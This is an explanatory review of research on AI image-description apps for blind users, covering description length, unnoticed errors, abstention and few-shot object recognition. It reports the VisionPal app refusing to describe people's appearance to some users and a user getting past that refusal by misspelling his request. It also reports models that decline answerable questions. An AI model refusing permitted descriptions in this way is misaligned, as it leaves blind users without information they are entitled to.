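Be My AI starts with a long description. That length was the main complaint in *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a University of Maryland study that Mirchandani reported on in October 2026. Eleven blind people tried the app in a laboratory and then used it for ten days in their own lives, with 418 interactions in all.

In daily use, participants typed or dictated a median of 10 words per interaction and received 160. Hearing 160 words takes about a minute at an ordinary speaking pace, though many screen reader users set a much faster speed. The app did not accept a question with the first photo, so anyone who already had a question had to hear the general description first. Six of the 11 participants considered this a critical limitation. One of them had photographed a room to find her keys and got a lot of information she did not want. Another,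 looking for a TV remote, would have been happy to hear only that it was not in the picture, so she could move on to the next photo.

Long descriptions did not always include the details participants wanted. In about 40% of the diary interactions, participants followed the app's description with a question asking for more. When the app told one participant only that there were several decorative pillows on the sofa, she asked what colour they were. One interaction in ten ended with the first description, compared with about one in three in the VisionPal study, where the first description was a single sentence. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues had asked their diary participants to experiment with ways of steering the app, so this difference doesn't show that longer descriptions cause more questions.

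Long descriptions can still be useful, because people can't ask about something they don't know is there. One participant photographed the view from her aeroplane window and was delighted to learn that another plane was parked beside hers. Long first descriptions may also reduce the number of questions people need to ask. People asked what something was in only 9% of the diary interactions, compared with 44% of a sample of 495 VizWiz questions. The researchers think this is because the app had usually named the object already. In the VisionPal study, one participant complained that getting all the information out of the app, which gave one-sentence descriptions, felt "like pulling teeth". She started few conversations because other apps gave her more without prompting.

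Long answers can also contain kinds of information that short ones leave out. Huh and colleagues hired 20 people experienced in describing images for blind people. These describers spent about four minutes on each answer and wrote 41 words on average. The researchers used GPT-4 to sort the sentences by what each contributed to the answer, and its labels agreed with human labels almost as well as the human labellers agreed with each other. In each cell below, the first figure is for questions answerable from the photo, and the second is for unanswerable ones.

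| Share of answers that include | Human experts | GPT-4V | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explanation | 35% / 58% | 69% / 84% | 5% / 11% |
| A suggestion, such as how to retake the photo | 6% / 27% | 35% / 63% | 2% / 7% |
| A comment on the quality of the photo | 24% / 50% | 56% / 67% | 5% / 6% |
| Information from outside the photo | 12% / 25% | 45% / 55% | 16% / 24% |
| A statement that the question can't be answered | 6% / 56% | 38% / 59% | 2% / 14% |

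The experts wrote more suggestions and comments on photo quality when the photo could not answer the question, which is when a user needs them. Gemini's answers averaged 16 words and were easy to listen to, but they seldom mentioned problems with the photo. GPT-4V's longer answers often did, but much of their extra length was of doubtful value. They offered suggestions for more than a third of the questions that the photo could answer, and nearly half of those answers included outside information, such as where a frozen dish comes from. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and their successors may well balance brevity and detail differently.

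Fiers points out that the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard for accessible websites, are far stricter about missing information in alt text than about excess information. The safest way for developers to comply is therefore to describe everything, which can make a page worse to use.

People in the Maryland study wanted different descriptions depending on the task and how much time they had. In an unfamiliar room, they welcomed detail that helped them picture their surroundings. When they were in a hurry, they wanted a yes or a no. One participant about to leave the house would have settled for hearing that his shirt had no stain. Preferences also differed from person to person. A man who had lost his sight later in life wanted to know the exact shade of blue, while a woman blind from birth was content with broad colour names.

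Several participants suggested starting with an overview and letting the user ask for more. One had tried to read a large restaurant menu, but the app kept leaving out whole sections. She would have preferred to hear a list of the sections first and then choose one. Such a list would shorten the first answer without hiding what else was there, and it would have revealed the missing sections. Others wanted to ask their question before taking the photo, which would have helped the person with the tin of beans who only wanted to know about the salt.

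### Photos of people and photos to share

A complete description needs different details when the user cares about the picture itself. One woman in the Maryland study used Be My AI to check how she looked in a photo. She told the app that she was the woman in the blue and white striped dress holding a white cane, then asked about her shoes and each of her earrings. A caption in the VizWiz style, such as "a woman in a striped dress holding a cane", would have told her only what she already knew.

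In the VisionPal study, a potter photographed his clay sculptures to learn how a sighted person would see them. He asked how large a mug's handle was compared with its body, and whether a piece looked "functional" or "realistic". He started 46 conversations, more than anyone else, because the one-sentence descriptions rarely covered these details. No reference caption could list every detail he might ask about, so a fair test of a description tool for this purpose would have to include questions like his.

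With photos of people, the missing details were often ones the model could probably detect but did not give. VisionPal usually refused to describe people. It repeatedly refused to tell one participant about gender or eye colour, but it described two other participants' own appearance without difficulty. One man accidentally got past the refusal by misspelling his request. Describing people was the stated goal in only 0.6% of entries, and checking one's own appearance in 2.3%, but these shares may understate demand because people tend to stop asking for what an app won't provide.

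One participant objected when the app called a scene a "warm setting". She wanted as much information as possible but did not think the app should tell her how to feel about it. Another participant, the one who had received repeated refusals, would have preferred a best guess with a caveat to no answer.

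## Errors that a blind user cannot see

One respondent to the 2025 survey by Garg and colleagues reported that an AI tool had identified a tin of pears as peaches, to which the respondent's husband is very allergic. This mistake would only have kept him from eating the pears, but the reverse could have put him in hospital. A sighted person would have seen the mistake on the label, but the two tins feel the same.

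The harm from an app therefore depends on how many of its errors the user catches as well as how many it makes:

unnoticed errors = number of photos × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

If an app describes 10 out of 100 photos incorrectly, a user who catches nine of the errors is misled once, while a user who catches five is misled five times.

The wording of a description does little to help a blind user spot errors, because a model can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one. Anders Søgaard, who worked on the 2025 tests by Karamolegkou and colleagues, said in an interview for *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) that "the most difficult questions receive the most confident answers". This is his impression of the models, since the tests measured whether answers were right and not how confident they sounded.

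### Omissions, partial errors, inventions and refusals

Some descriptions leave out something the user needs. One survey respondent wanted the name of a lipstick's colour and heard everything on the packaging except that. People notice an omission when they are waiting for a particular detail, but not when they don't know the detail exists. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) gives the example of a medicine description that leaves out a warning label.

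In a partial error, the description gets the general kind of thing right but a detail wrong, as with the pears. Respondents had also heard garlic powder described as turmeric and frozen shrimp as frozen chicken. One tool recognised a bottle of lotion but named the wrong variety. The lotion left a white cast on the user's skin, and the user found out only when someone mentioned it.

Some descriptions include things that are not in the photo, such as a family picture in an empty frame. Some completely wrong descriptions are easy to catch by touch. For example, respondents had heard a pair of boots described as food and green beans described as spark plugs.

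Abstention means the system declines to describe the photo or says it is unsure. This avoids giving the user false information but may leave them with no information.

Garg and colleagues asked how often respondents met different errors in product captions from the tool they used most.

| Error | Average frequency (1 = never, 6 = very frequently) |
|---|---|
| Accurate, but missing critical information | 3.82 |
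| Only partially correct | 3.32 |
| Not accurate | 3.24 |
| Extra details that are incorrect | 3.01 |
| Completely made up | 2.66 |

This ranking covers only errors that people noticed. More than half of the respondents said they rarely or never checked a product caption with a sighted person, so they could have missed many partial errors. Some discovered errors by accident. One noticed that a prescription was taking too long to finish and called the pharmacy.

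### What survey respondents trusted AI with

Respondents relied on AI less when a mistake would be more serious. About two-thirds would mostly or always use AI alone to read a food label, but only 37% would do so to check allergens, 31% to compare two products and about 27% to check expiry dates. Medicine labels don't fit this pattern well, as 45% would mostly or always use AI alone to read them. When safety mattered most, 53% leaned towards human help, compared with 44% when accuracy mattered most.

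They also used more than one tool. Besides Be My AI, Seeing AI and the other popular tools, 26 of the 86 used Access AI, 23 used TapTapSee, 13 used Google Gemini, 11 used Microsoft Copilot and 10 used Google Lookout. To get the information they wanted, nearly half needed two to four minutes with their main tool, and 63% needed two or three photos.

A user who knew that a photo was blurred could at least distrust its description. Garg and colleagues asked how much each problem affected captions and how well the tools helped users detect it. Both scales ran from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("to a great extent").

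| Problem | Effect on captions | Help in detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | 3.54 | 2.75 |
| Blur | 3.50 | 2.74 |
| Distance to the object | 3.45 | 2.22 |
| Hand position | 3.35 | 2.12 |
| Lighting | 3.15 | 2.35 |
| Rotation | 3.13 | 2.58 |

Respondents thought distance and hand position mattered nearly as much as blur but got much less help with them. Users of Be My AI reported more help with blur than users of Seeing AI did (2.92 versus 2.27), though each group had only about 25 people.

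Even when a tool rejected a photo, few respondents were confident they knew why. Their average rating fell between "slightly" and "somewhat" confident, and only six of the 86 were very or extremely confident. One said it was hard to tell whether the problem was the light, the angle or where the object was. Several wanted the feedback before they took the photo, while they could still move the phone.

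### How many errors people catch

*Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024) measured how many errors people catch. Hong and Kacorri delivered an iPhone and 15 grocery products to the homes of 12 blind and low-vision people. The products included Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, two flavours of sparkling water, and dill and oregano. Participants photographed each product twice with a recognition app, URCam, which Hong and Kacorri had trained on blind people's photos of the same products. After hearing the app name a product, participants said whether the name was right and how certain they were.

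URCam was right 76% of the time. On average, participants caught 49% of its errors.

| What happened | Average number of trials per person | Share in which the person was certain or very certain |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right name | 21.8 | 90% |
| Accepted a wrong name | 3.7 | 84% |
| Rejected a wrong name | 3.2 | 76% |
| Rejected a right name | 0.8 | 40% |

Participants were nearly as certain about the wrong names they accepted as about the right ones, so their certainty was almost no help in picking out the remaining errors. The averages imply that about 14% of all accepted names were wrong, as were about 14% of those accepted with certainty.

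Touch helped with some products. One man could tell diced tomatoes from chicken broth because the broth moved more like a liquid. Touch was little use for telling Coca-Cola from Diet Coke. Another participant caught an error only because the app had called both flavours of sparkling water apricot. Practice didn't help participants catch more errors, at least within one session. They decided faster the second time through the products, but caught 46% of errors, compared with 51% the first time, a difference small enough to be chance.

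Eight of the 12 participants nevertheless said that identifying errors was not difficult, understandably, since nobody had told them about the errors they missed. In daily life, too, an error that the user doesn't catch seems like a correct answer and raises their opinion of the app.

The 49% may not apply to current apps. Several products were hard to tell apart by touch, which made errors harder to catch than in many kitchens. But participants knew which 15 products were on the table, so any other answer would have been obviously wrong. URCam gave only a product name, whereas a vision-language model gives a longer description, which has more clues for the user to check but also more details that could be wrong.

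### Warnings and second opinions

*Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues, 2016) found that people could believe a caption even after being warned that it might be wrong. The researchers told six blind Twitter users that some captions would be wrong, then asked them to go through 14 tweets with captions from Microsoft's software. Some captions also included the software's confidence level.

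One tweet from Hillary Clinton included a photo of her walking onto a stage. The automatic caption, which began with a warning of low confidence, described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant reconciled this with the tweet's message about the country's best days by imagining that the man was older. She had said that she only half trusted captions and normally asked her daughter before sharing a photo, but she would probably have shared this one.

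MacLeod and colleagues then tested the wording of warnings on 100 blind and visually impaired people. Some heard captions that stressed the chance of being right, such as an 80% chance that the picture showed a cat. Others heard the same captions worded to stress the chance of error, such as a 20% chance of being wrong. When a caption didn't fit its tweet, stressing error lowered average trust from 2.0 to 1.8 on a three-point scale. Whether the warning used numbers or words made no difference.

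This effect was small and appeared where people already had a reason for doubt. Stressing the chance of error did not lower trust in captions that fitted their tweets, and it raised the captions' average helpfulness rating from 3.8 to 4.0 out of 5. One of those captions described two otters as a bear, under a tweet asking for wildlife photos. Peaches in a kitchen cupboard are just as believable, so a general warning would probably do little to expose that error. A warning can also mislead if the software's confidence score is wrong, as when it gave a 98% chance that an alligator on a golf course was a horse.

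Comparing several descriptions of a photo can help blind users notice unreliable claims. Chen and colleagues built a prototype that collects three descriptions of a photo from each of three models, then summarises where the nine descriptions agree and differ. It can also include the differences in a single description, such as a "red, pink, or magenta" chair. In a study, 15 blind and low-vision people identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims with this approach as with a single description. Fourteen of the 15 preferred being given the variations.

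Agreement between models is still weak evidence that they are right. In the product test, three models mistook Sprite Zero for Pepsi Zero, and a user who compared only those three would have found no disagreement. Models may share training data and guess in similar ways, so they can make the same mistake.

### Harm reported by users

In a 2025 survey, the American Foundation for the Blind asked AI users about harm. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analysed answers from 622 people who used AI to describe images or read text aloud, 290 of them blind or low-vision. The survey also covered sighted people, with and without other disabilities.

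Sixty-one blind and low-vision users (21%) said an AI mistake had hurt them, compared with 9% in each of the two sighted groups. One user had asked AI to help with inaccessible tax forms and avoided serious filing mistakes only by checking with a person. Another asked for the directions on a tube of skin medicine and was told to chew four tablets twice a day. That error was easy to catch, but a wrong dose that sounded plausible would not be.

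The difference between 21% and 9% doesn't show that each error does more harm to blind users, because they use these tools far more often. About half of them used AI descriptions every day, compared with 9% of sighted users. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that the difference also arises because blind users cannot check the image and more often use AI for medical or financial information. The survey can't separate these causes. It also counts only mistakes that people discovered, so the figure for blind users is probably too low.

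Fifty-nine per cent of disabled users, most of whom were blind or low-vision, called the descriptions "mostly accurate", compared with 52% of nondisabled users. One possible reason is that people who can see the image notice more mistakes. A panel of 32 experts convened by the American Foundation for the Blind had predicted in 2025 that AI picture descriptions could contain mistakes that users would not notice.

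### When a system should decline

A system could avoid some errors by not describing the photos for which its confidence is lowest. Whether this helps depends on how well its confidence separates right descriptions from wrong ones.

Suppose an app describes 100 flawed photos with 75% accuracy, roughly GPT-4.1's result in the product test, and then withholds the 20 descriptions with the lowest confidence.

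| | Right descriptions heard | Wrong descriptions heard | Right descriptions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| App describes every photo | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| App declines 20, poor confidence estimates | 60 | 20 | 15 |
| App declines 20, good confidence estimates | 71 | 9 | 4 |

With poor estimates, the 20 photos are effectively a random selection, so 15 of the lost descriptions were right and the remaining descriptions are still only 75% accurate. With good estimates, 16 of the 20 lost descriptions were wrong, and the accuracy of the remaining descriptions rises to 89%.

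Both cases correspond to results for one small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026). The measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. It was 0.49 when the model stated its confidence in words and 0.92 for an internal confidence signal on the same answers. The 16 errors in the table follow from 0.92 if the confidence scores for right and wrong answers form bell curves of equal width.

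Declining also has a cost. Let a right description be worth 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong description −*L*. The total values are then:

- every photo described: 75 − 25*L*
- 20 declined, poor estimates: 60 − 20*L*
- 20 declined, good estimates: 71 − 9*L*

With good estimates, declining is worthwhile if *L*, the harm of a wrong description relative to the benefit of a right one, is above 0.25. With poor estimates, *L* has to be above 3. But when *L* is 3, the benefit and harm of describing every photo cancel out (75 − 75 = 0). Above 3, the user would be better off without the app, so random refusals are never the best choice.

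When a system should decline to describe a photo also depends on the task. If an error does *L* times as much harm as a right description does good, declining is better when the probability of a right description is below *L* / (1 + *L*). That threshold is 50% if the harm and the good are equal, and 90% if the harm is nine times as great. Someone choosing a soup might accept a less certain guess than someone checking for peaches.

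### Whether models can tell when they are wrong

Some models' confidence scores are useless for filtering out wrong answers. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 2,000 questions about images with an average confidence of 99.9%, but only 55.6% of the answers were right. Every answer had a confidence of at least 90%, so a 90% cut-off would not have filtered out any of them.

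Good calibration alone does not solve the problem. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right. A model that assigns 95% confidence to every answer and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't help decide which answers to withhold. Neither this study nor the one on Qwen2-VL-2B reports results on blind people's photos.

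In *Lost in Contrast*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested abstention on VizWiz by giving nine open models 512 photos with questions, of which 166 were officially labelled "unanswerable". Their main score gives credit for a correct answer and for declining an unanswerable question, so a model that declined everything would score 32% and one that never declined could score at most about 68%.

They found that a common way of reducing false answers also suppresses refusals. The method, visual contrastive decoding, runs a model on the photo and on a noisy copy, then favours words that the real photo makes more likely. If the instructions allow the model to reply "UNKNOWN", the noisy copy usually raises the probability of that reply more than the real photo does. Subtracting the noisy copy's result then makes a refusal less likely. Zhang and colleagues changed the score for each possible next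 word to

score = *g* + α(*c* − *r*)

Here *g*, *c* and *r* are logarithms of the word's probability, and α sets the strength of the correction. *g* is computed from the real photo with permission to decline, *c* from the real photo without that permission, and *r* from the noisy copy without it. Because *r* is computed without permission to decline, subtracting it can't cancel the effect of that permission.

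This method beat the best existing alternative on all nine models, by an average of 7.4 points. A version that used no image instead of the noisy copy also did, by an average of 8.4 points. Both also beat ordinary contrastive decoding when wrong answers were penalized and refusals earned nothing, so the gains did not come only from credit for refusing.

But the VizWiz labels record whether a photo contains the answer, not whether a given model can find it. A model could decline to answer every "unanswerable" VizWiz question and still make errors like GPT-4.1's in the product test, which were all on photos in which people could identify the product. Zhang and colleagues also did not test the commercial models behind the most popular description apps.

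*From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) raises another problem with tests of this type, which tell the model that some questions have no answer. A model that declines to answer in these tests may not decline when a user simply asks what is in a photo.

How often a model declines to answer also depends on how the option to decline is worded. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested small models on questions about foggy scenes. At a visibility of 7.8 metres, one Qwen model declined 85% of the questions when it could answer that the image was unclear, but 53% when it could answer "I don't know". Another model, Smol-2.2B, answered that the image was unclear for 96% of the clean images.

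Models that decline unanswerable questions often decline answerable ones too. When Karamolegkou and colleagues told open models to express uncertainty about blind people's videos, some became only slightly better at declining unanswerable questions, and others began to decline questions they could have answered. In *VisionTrap* (2025), a LLaVA model correctly flagged 97% of unanswerable questions but also labelled almost all of the answerable ones unanswerable.

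URCam said "Don't know" instead of naming a product when its confidence was below 40% or spread too evenly over the products. This happened in about eight of each person's 30 trials, and participants usually turned the product round and tried again until they heard a name. Still, 24% of the names were wrong.

An app can also refuse a request for reasons unrelated to photo quality. In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, the app refused to read names or addresses on some participants' letters but read out salary details for others. A user who hears only a refusal can't tell whether a sharper photo would help.

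### Why people accept imperfect descriptions

Many blind people would still rather have a description that might be wrong than none. One of the six Twitter users lost confidence after learning how wrong the captions had been, but he still preferred more information and wanted to decide for himself whether to trust it. Another preferred less information, as long as it was reliable, because she did not want to share the wrong picture.

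Privacy is another reason. In the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, 60% of description users would prefer AI to a human reader for sensitive information if the tool did not save or share the images. Only 17% of disabled users would prefer AI if the tool shared images with a technology company. People also value doing things without help. Most participants in Hong and Kacorri's study checked their photos without a sighted person, even though many found framing difficult.

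There are good reasons not to make apps refuse to describe a photo whenever they might be wrong. A person who reads for the user can also make mistakes, may not be available and will see private documents such as bank statements. The survey by Garg and colleagues suggests that many users already take risk into account, since they ask people for help more often with allergens than with ordinary food labels.

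But people can weigh a risk sensibly only if they know roughly how large it is. Participants in the diary study used the app to identify medicines, check allergens and judge whether food was cooked. They rated its trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average, although 22% of its answers to follow-up questions contained false information. They were all experienced users of such apps, so inexperience doesn't explain their trust.

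An app could describe what is clear in a photo and flag only the uncertain details, rather than describing everything or refusing altogether. For example, it could report that a tin contains fruit but that the name of the fruit is too blurred to read. That would be enough for someone putting away the shopping, and someone with a peach allergy in the family would know to take another photo or ask a person.

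## How a model learns an object from a few photos

A blind person can teach an app to recognise a talking-book player by taking a few photos of it and giving the app its name, even if web captions rarely mention such players. This is few-shot learning, which adapts a model to a new object or task using a handful of examples. Unlike zero-shot recognition, it doesn't rely on the model having already learned what a name such as "Victor Reader Stream" refers to.

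### Four ways to use the examples

The simplest method leaves the model unchanged. An image encoder turns each example photo into a list of numbers, and the app averages the lists for each object to get that object's prototype. The app then gives a new photo the name of the object whose prototype is closest to the photo's own list. To add an object, the app stores one more prototype.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. The software runs the model on the examples, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the errors, makes those changes and repeats. It can adjust the whole model or only the last layer, which chooses among the owner's objects. In a variant called MAML, developers first train the model on many practice tasks to find starting weights that need only a few of these steps.

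In another method, called CNAPs, a separate network processes all the examples once and outputs the weights of a classifier for the owner's objects, plus some numbers that adjust the encoder. Developers have to train this network beforehand on other people's objects.

With a vision-language model, the app can put the labeled example photos in the prompt along with the new photo. The model's weights stay the same, but the app has to supply the examples again with every question. If an encoder cuts each photo into 576 squares, five photos of each of ten objects add 28,800 pieces of input to each prompt.

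*Memory Efficient Meta-Learning with Large Images* (Bronskill, Massiceti and colleagues, 2021) timed the first three approaches on ORBIT videos, all with the same type of encoder.

| Method | What changes | Average time to learn one person's objects |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | Nothing in the encoder; the app stores one average per object | 1.7 seconds |
| Generated classifier (CNAPs) | A new classifier and small adjustments to the encoder | 2.9 seconds |
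| Fine-tuning with MAML | The network's weights, in 15 steps | 118 seconds |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | The last layer's weights, in 50 steps | 140 seconds |

Storage also matters if a company keeps a separate model for every customer. *FiT* (Shysheya, Bronskill and colleagues, 2022) compared fine-tuning a whole network with its own method, which adjusts only a small set of weights. Full fine-tuning meant storing 23.5 million numbers per person, or about 94 megabytes at four bytes each. FiT stored about 30,000, or 0.12 megabytes, and was almost exactly as accurate on ORBIT. Prototypes needed even less storage.

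### A prototype in two dimensions

An encoder's list usually has hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same with two. For *k* example photos, where *f*(*x*) is the encoder's list for photo *x*:

prototype = [*f*(*x*₁) + *f*(*x*₂) + … + *f*(*x*ₖ)] / *k*

Suppose someone teaches an app a cane and a remote control with three photos of each.

| Object | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Prototype |
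|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cane | (0, 4) | (1, 5) | (2, 3) | (1, 4) |
| Remote control | (5, 1) | (6, 0) | (4, 2) | (5, 1) |

A new photo of the cane comes out at (2, 2). Its distances from the prototypes are:

- cane: √[(2 − 1)² + (2 − 4)²] = √5 ≈ 2.24
- remote control: √[(2 − 5)² + (2 − 1)²] = √10 ≈ 3.16

The cane is nearer, so the app gets it right.

Suppose the owner's thumb covered part of the lens in the third cane photo, and the encoder put that photo at (−4, 9) instead of (2, 3). The cane's prototype moves to (−1, 6), which is √(3² + 4²) = 5 away from the new photo. The remote control's prototype is still only 3.16 away, so the app calls the cane a remote control.

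A flawed photo normally spoils only its own description, but if it is one of the examples the model learned from, it can spoil the descriptions of many later photos, even good ones, until the owner replaces it. The owner may have no way of knowing which example to replace.

Taking more examples makes each one matter less. If the cane had ten examples averaging (1, 4), and one of them moved by the same amount, the prototype would move only to (0.4, 4.6). The new photo would be 3.05 away, just close enough for the right answer. Discarding the bad photo works better here, because the two good ones average (0.5, 4.5), which is 2.92 from the new photo. But the app would have to detect that the photo was bad, and if it has only two examples and they disagree, it can't identify the bad one.

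Like zero-shot CLIP, the method has no built-in "none of these" option, so the app will label a kettle as a cane or a remote control unless the developer sets a maximum distance for a match.

### The ORBIT benchmark

The ORBIT benchmark was the first large test of these methods on blind people's own videos. In the ORBIT study, Massiceti and colleagues used 44 people's videos to train the models and 6 people's to choose settings. They kept the remaining 17 people, who had filmed 158 objects, for the test. For each of them, the test went as follows:

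1. The model received the person's clean videos and the names of the objects in them.
2. It used them to learn to tell that person's objects apart. Each person had at least five objects, and some had as many as 12.
3. It then named the object in every frame of the person's clutter videos. In an easier version of the test, it named objects in clean videos that the researchers had held back.

The models learned from up to 64 frames of each clean video, so an object with six videos could have 384 pictures.

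The researchers repeated the test with models trained on Meta-Dataset, a collection of ten image datasets that includes pictures of birds, traffic signs and handwritten characters. The table shows the share of frames in which each model named the object correctly.

| Method | Clean, trained on ORBIT | Clutter, trained on ORBIT | Clean, trained on Meta-Dataset | Clutter, trained on Meta-Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
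| Prototypes | 65.2% | 50.3% | 59.0% | 47.0% |
| Generated classifier (CNAPs) | 66.2% | 51.5% | 51.9% | 41.6% |
| MAML | 70.6% | 51.7% | 42.6% | 24.4% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 69.5% | 53.7% | 61.0% | 48.5% |

Clutter is the more realistic test, because people rarely need an app to identify an object that sits alone. The four methods trained on ORBIT scored within four points of each other in clutter, and each average has a margin of error of nearly two points. Fine-tuning had a small lead but needed about 100 times as much computation as prototypes.

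These scores are well above chance but well below the best possible score of 95%. People in the test group had about nine objects each, so random guessing would be right about 11% of the time. The best possible score is below 100% because the object is out of view in some frames.

An owner who kept the phone pointed at the object would usually get a correct name fairly soon. On average, the first correct answer came 14% to 21% of the way through a clutter video, or two to three seconds into a 15-second video. But the owner might hear several wrong names first and would not know which name to believe. If the app waited until the end of the video and gave its most frequent answer, it would be right for 58% to 63% of the clutter videos.

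The averages also hide large differences between people. With prototypes, accuracy in clutter was as low as 25% for some people. Part of the reason may be how many objects a person owns, since accuracy fell as the researchers let each person have more. Someone with three similar remote controls also has a harder test than someone with a remote control, a hat and a watering can.

Training on Meta-Dataset made every method worse. MAML lost 27 points on cluttered scenes, while prototypes lost only 3. MAML depends on starting weights that suit the tasks it will be used for, and training on tidy pictures probably produced unsuitable ones.

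### ORBIT results since 2021

Much of the improvement since then came from giving the models larger pictures. The 2021 benchmark shrank every frame to 84 by 84 pixels, which blurs the buttons on a remote control together. Training on larger frames took too much memory. Bronskill and colleagues solved this by running all the examples through the network but calculating corrections from only a random few. With 224 by 224 pixel frames, the prototype method's accuracy in cluttered scenes rose from 50.3% to 61.4% with the same type of encoder, and to 66.3% with a newer one.

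| Method | Year | Frames correct in clutter |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes, small frames | 2021 | 50.3% |
| Prototypes, larger frames | 2021 | 61.4% |
| Prototypes, larger frames and newer encoder | 2021 | 66.3% |
| FiT | 2022 | 67.4% |
| Fine-tuning a whole network (BiT) | 2022 | 67.7% |
| Winner of the ORBIT challenge | 2022 | 71.7% |

The 71.7% appears to be the highest published score on the standard test. *Improving ProtoNet for Few-Shot Video Object Recognition* (Gu, Chi and colleagues, 2022) reached it by making four changes to the prototype method, which had scored 66.3%. The largest gain, 2.9 points, came from adjusting each prototype based on the same person's other prototypes, which pushed them further apart. Sampling frames evenly from the whole of each video added 1.5 points, and artificially varying the training pictures added 0.9.

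Discarding clips in which most frames seemed to contain no object added only 0.1 points. This doesn't show that bad examples are harmless, because the ORBIT team had already rejected videos that missed the object, and the filter targeted only empty frames. It would have kept a clip that clearly showed the wrong thing, such as somebody's thumb.

CVPR Daily, a conference newspaper, reported in 2022 that the challenge's two winning teams, from Huawei Canada and the Australian National University, had improved accuracy by 8 to 10 points. Gu and colleagues, the Huawei team, gained 8.4 points over the 63.3% they got by running the official code themselves, or 5.4 points over the published 66.3%. A team called USTCxNetEaseFuxi won another ORBIT contest in 2023, but the VizWiz (2023) workshop page lists the winners without their scores.

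Changing fewer weights can make fine-tuning more accurate. Basu, Massiceti and colleagues (2023), in *Strong Baselines for Parameter Efficient Few-Shot Fine-tuning*, tested this with two versions of a network that has about 22 million weights. Adjusting only about 18,600 of them, which rescale and shift the signals between layers, gave accuracies of 67.8% and 68.8% on ORBIT, compared with 63.1% and 66.6% for adjusting all of them. A network with millions of adjustable weights can probably fit incidental details of a few videos, such as the tablecloth, too easily. These scores aren't in the table above because the researchers reduced the number of examples.

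Fine-tuning a small share of the weights mainly saved storage. In the same study, it was usually only 1.3 to 1.9 times as fast as fine-tuning all of them, because the software still had to trace errors back through the whole network.

It is less clear how much a model gains from training on other blind people's videos. With the newer encoder, prototypes trained on Meta-Dataset scored 63.0% in clutter, 3.3 points below those trained on ORBIT, the same gap as in 2021. But FiT, using an encoder of the same type trained only on ImageNet's web photos, scored 65.7%, within the margin of error of the ORBIT-trained prototypes. A method from *Contextual Squeeze-and-Excitation for Efficient Few-Shot Image Classification* (2022), also trained on Meta-Dataset, slightly outperformed fine-tuning in clutter with a small fraction of the computation. A good general encoder may therefore make up for much of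 the lack of training on blind people's videos.

All of these networks are far smaller than the vision-language models in current description apps. Karamolegkou and colleagues ran such models on ORBIT videos in 2025, but they asked the models to name each object without first showing them the owner's examples.

### Teaching a vision-language model a personal object

A vision-language model may recognise a mug without knowing whose it is. One solution is to teach it a new word. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) added a word meaning "my cup" to the vocabulary of PaliGemma, a small open model. It trained only the list of numbers that represents this word, using yes/no questions about whether the cup was in a picture.

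After training, the model answered more than 95% of the questions correctly for every object. However, the researchers had also photographed the objects that the model might confuse with the right one, each from more than ten angles. A blind owner would have to do the same for every similar cup in the cupboard, or the app would need to get photos of similar objects from another source.

Other methods skip training for each object. Seifi, Gardier and colleagues (2026), in *Ego*, describe one that works in three steps:

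1. The model looks at a photo of the object and writes keywords that describe it.
2. The software finds the parts of the photo that most influenced those keywords and stores the model's internal representation of them, up to about a fifth of the photo.
3. When the owner takes a new photo, the software puts the stored parts and the object's name in the prompt.

The test compared Ego with three other methods on 40 objects, characters, people and landmarks. RAP uses a model fine-tuned on 210,000 examples of personal objects. R2P stores a written description with each photo, and PeKit uses a separate program to cut the object out of its background. Recall is the share of photos of an object in which the method found it. Precision is the share of the method's "yes, it's here" answers that were right.

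| Method | Example photos | Time to add an object | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | 1 | None, after 24 hours of training | 47.8% | 93.7% |
| R2P | 1 | 6.0 seconds | 53.1% | 85.6% |
| Ego | 1 | 1.4 seconds | 77.2% | 83.4% |
| PeKit | 5 | 21.3 seconds | 74.8% | 91.0% |
| Ego | 5 | 7.0 seconds | 85.0% | 86.4% |

RAP found the most objects, but more than half of its positive answers were wrong, so someone using it to search a room for their keys would hear a lot of false alarms.

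With one example photo, putting the whole photo in the prompt worked better than Ego, scoring 84.1 against 80.4 on F1, which combines precision and recall. Keywords without a picture scored only 71.3, so a written description is a poor substitute for a photo. Ego's advantage is that it reduces each photo to a fifth of the space in the prompt, so five photos fit in the space of one whole photo. Using five raised Ego's score to 85.7.

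More photos did not always help. On a harder set of objects and people from YouTube videos, using five photos instead of one lowered Ego's recall from 77.0% to 65.9% with the larger of two models. Precision rose, but the combined score fell from 79.1 to 75.1.

Similar objects cause a different problem. If an app describes two remote controls separately, it may store "a black remote with rubber buttons" for both. *ReCoG* (Yu and Kweon, 2026) proposes storing the differences instead. The software shows a vision-language model one photo of each of two objects and has it write down what distinguishes them. When a new photo arrives, CLIP picks the three stored objects most similar to it. The model then compares these two at a time using the stored differences, and the object that wins the most comparisons is the answer.

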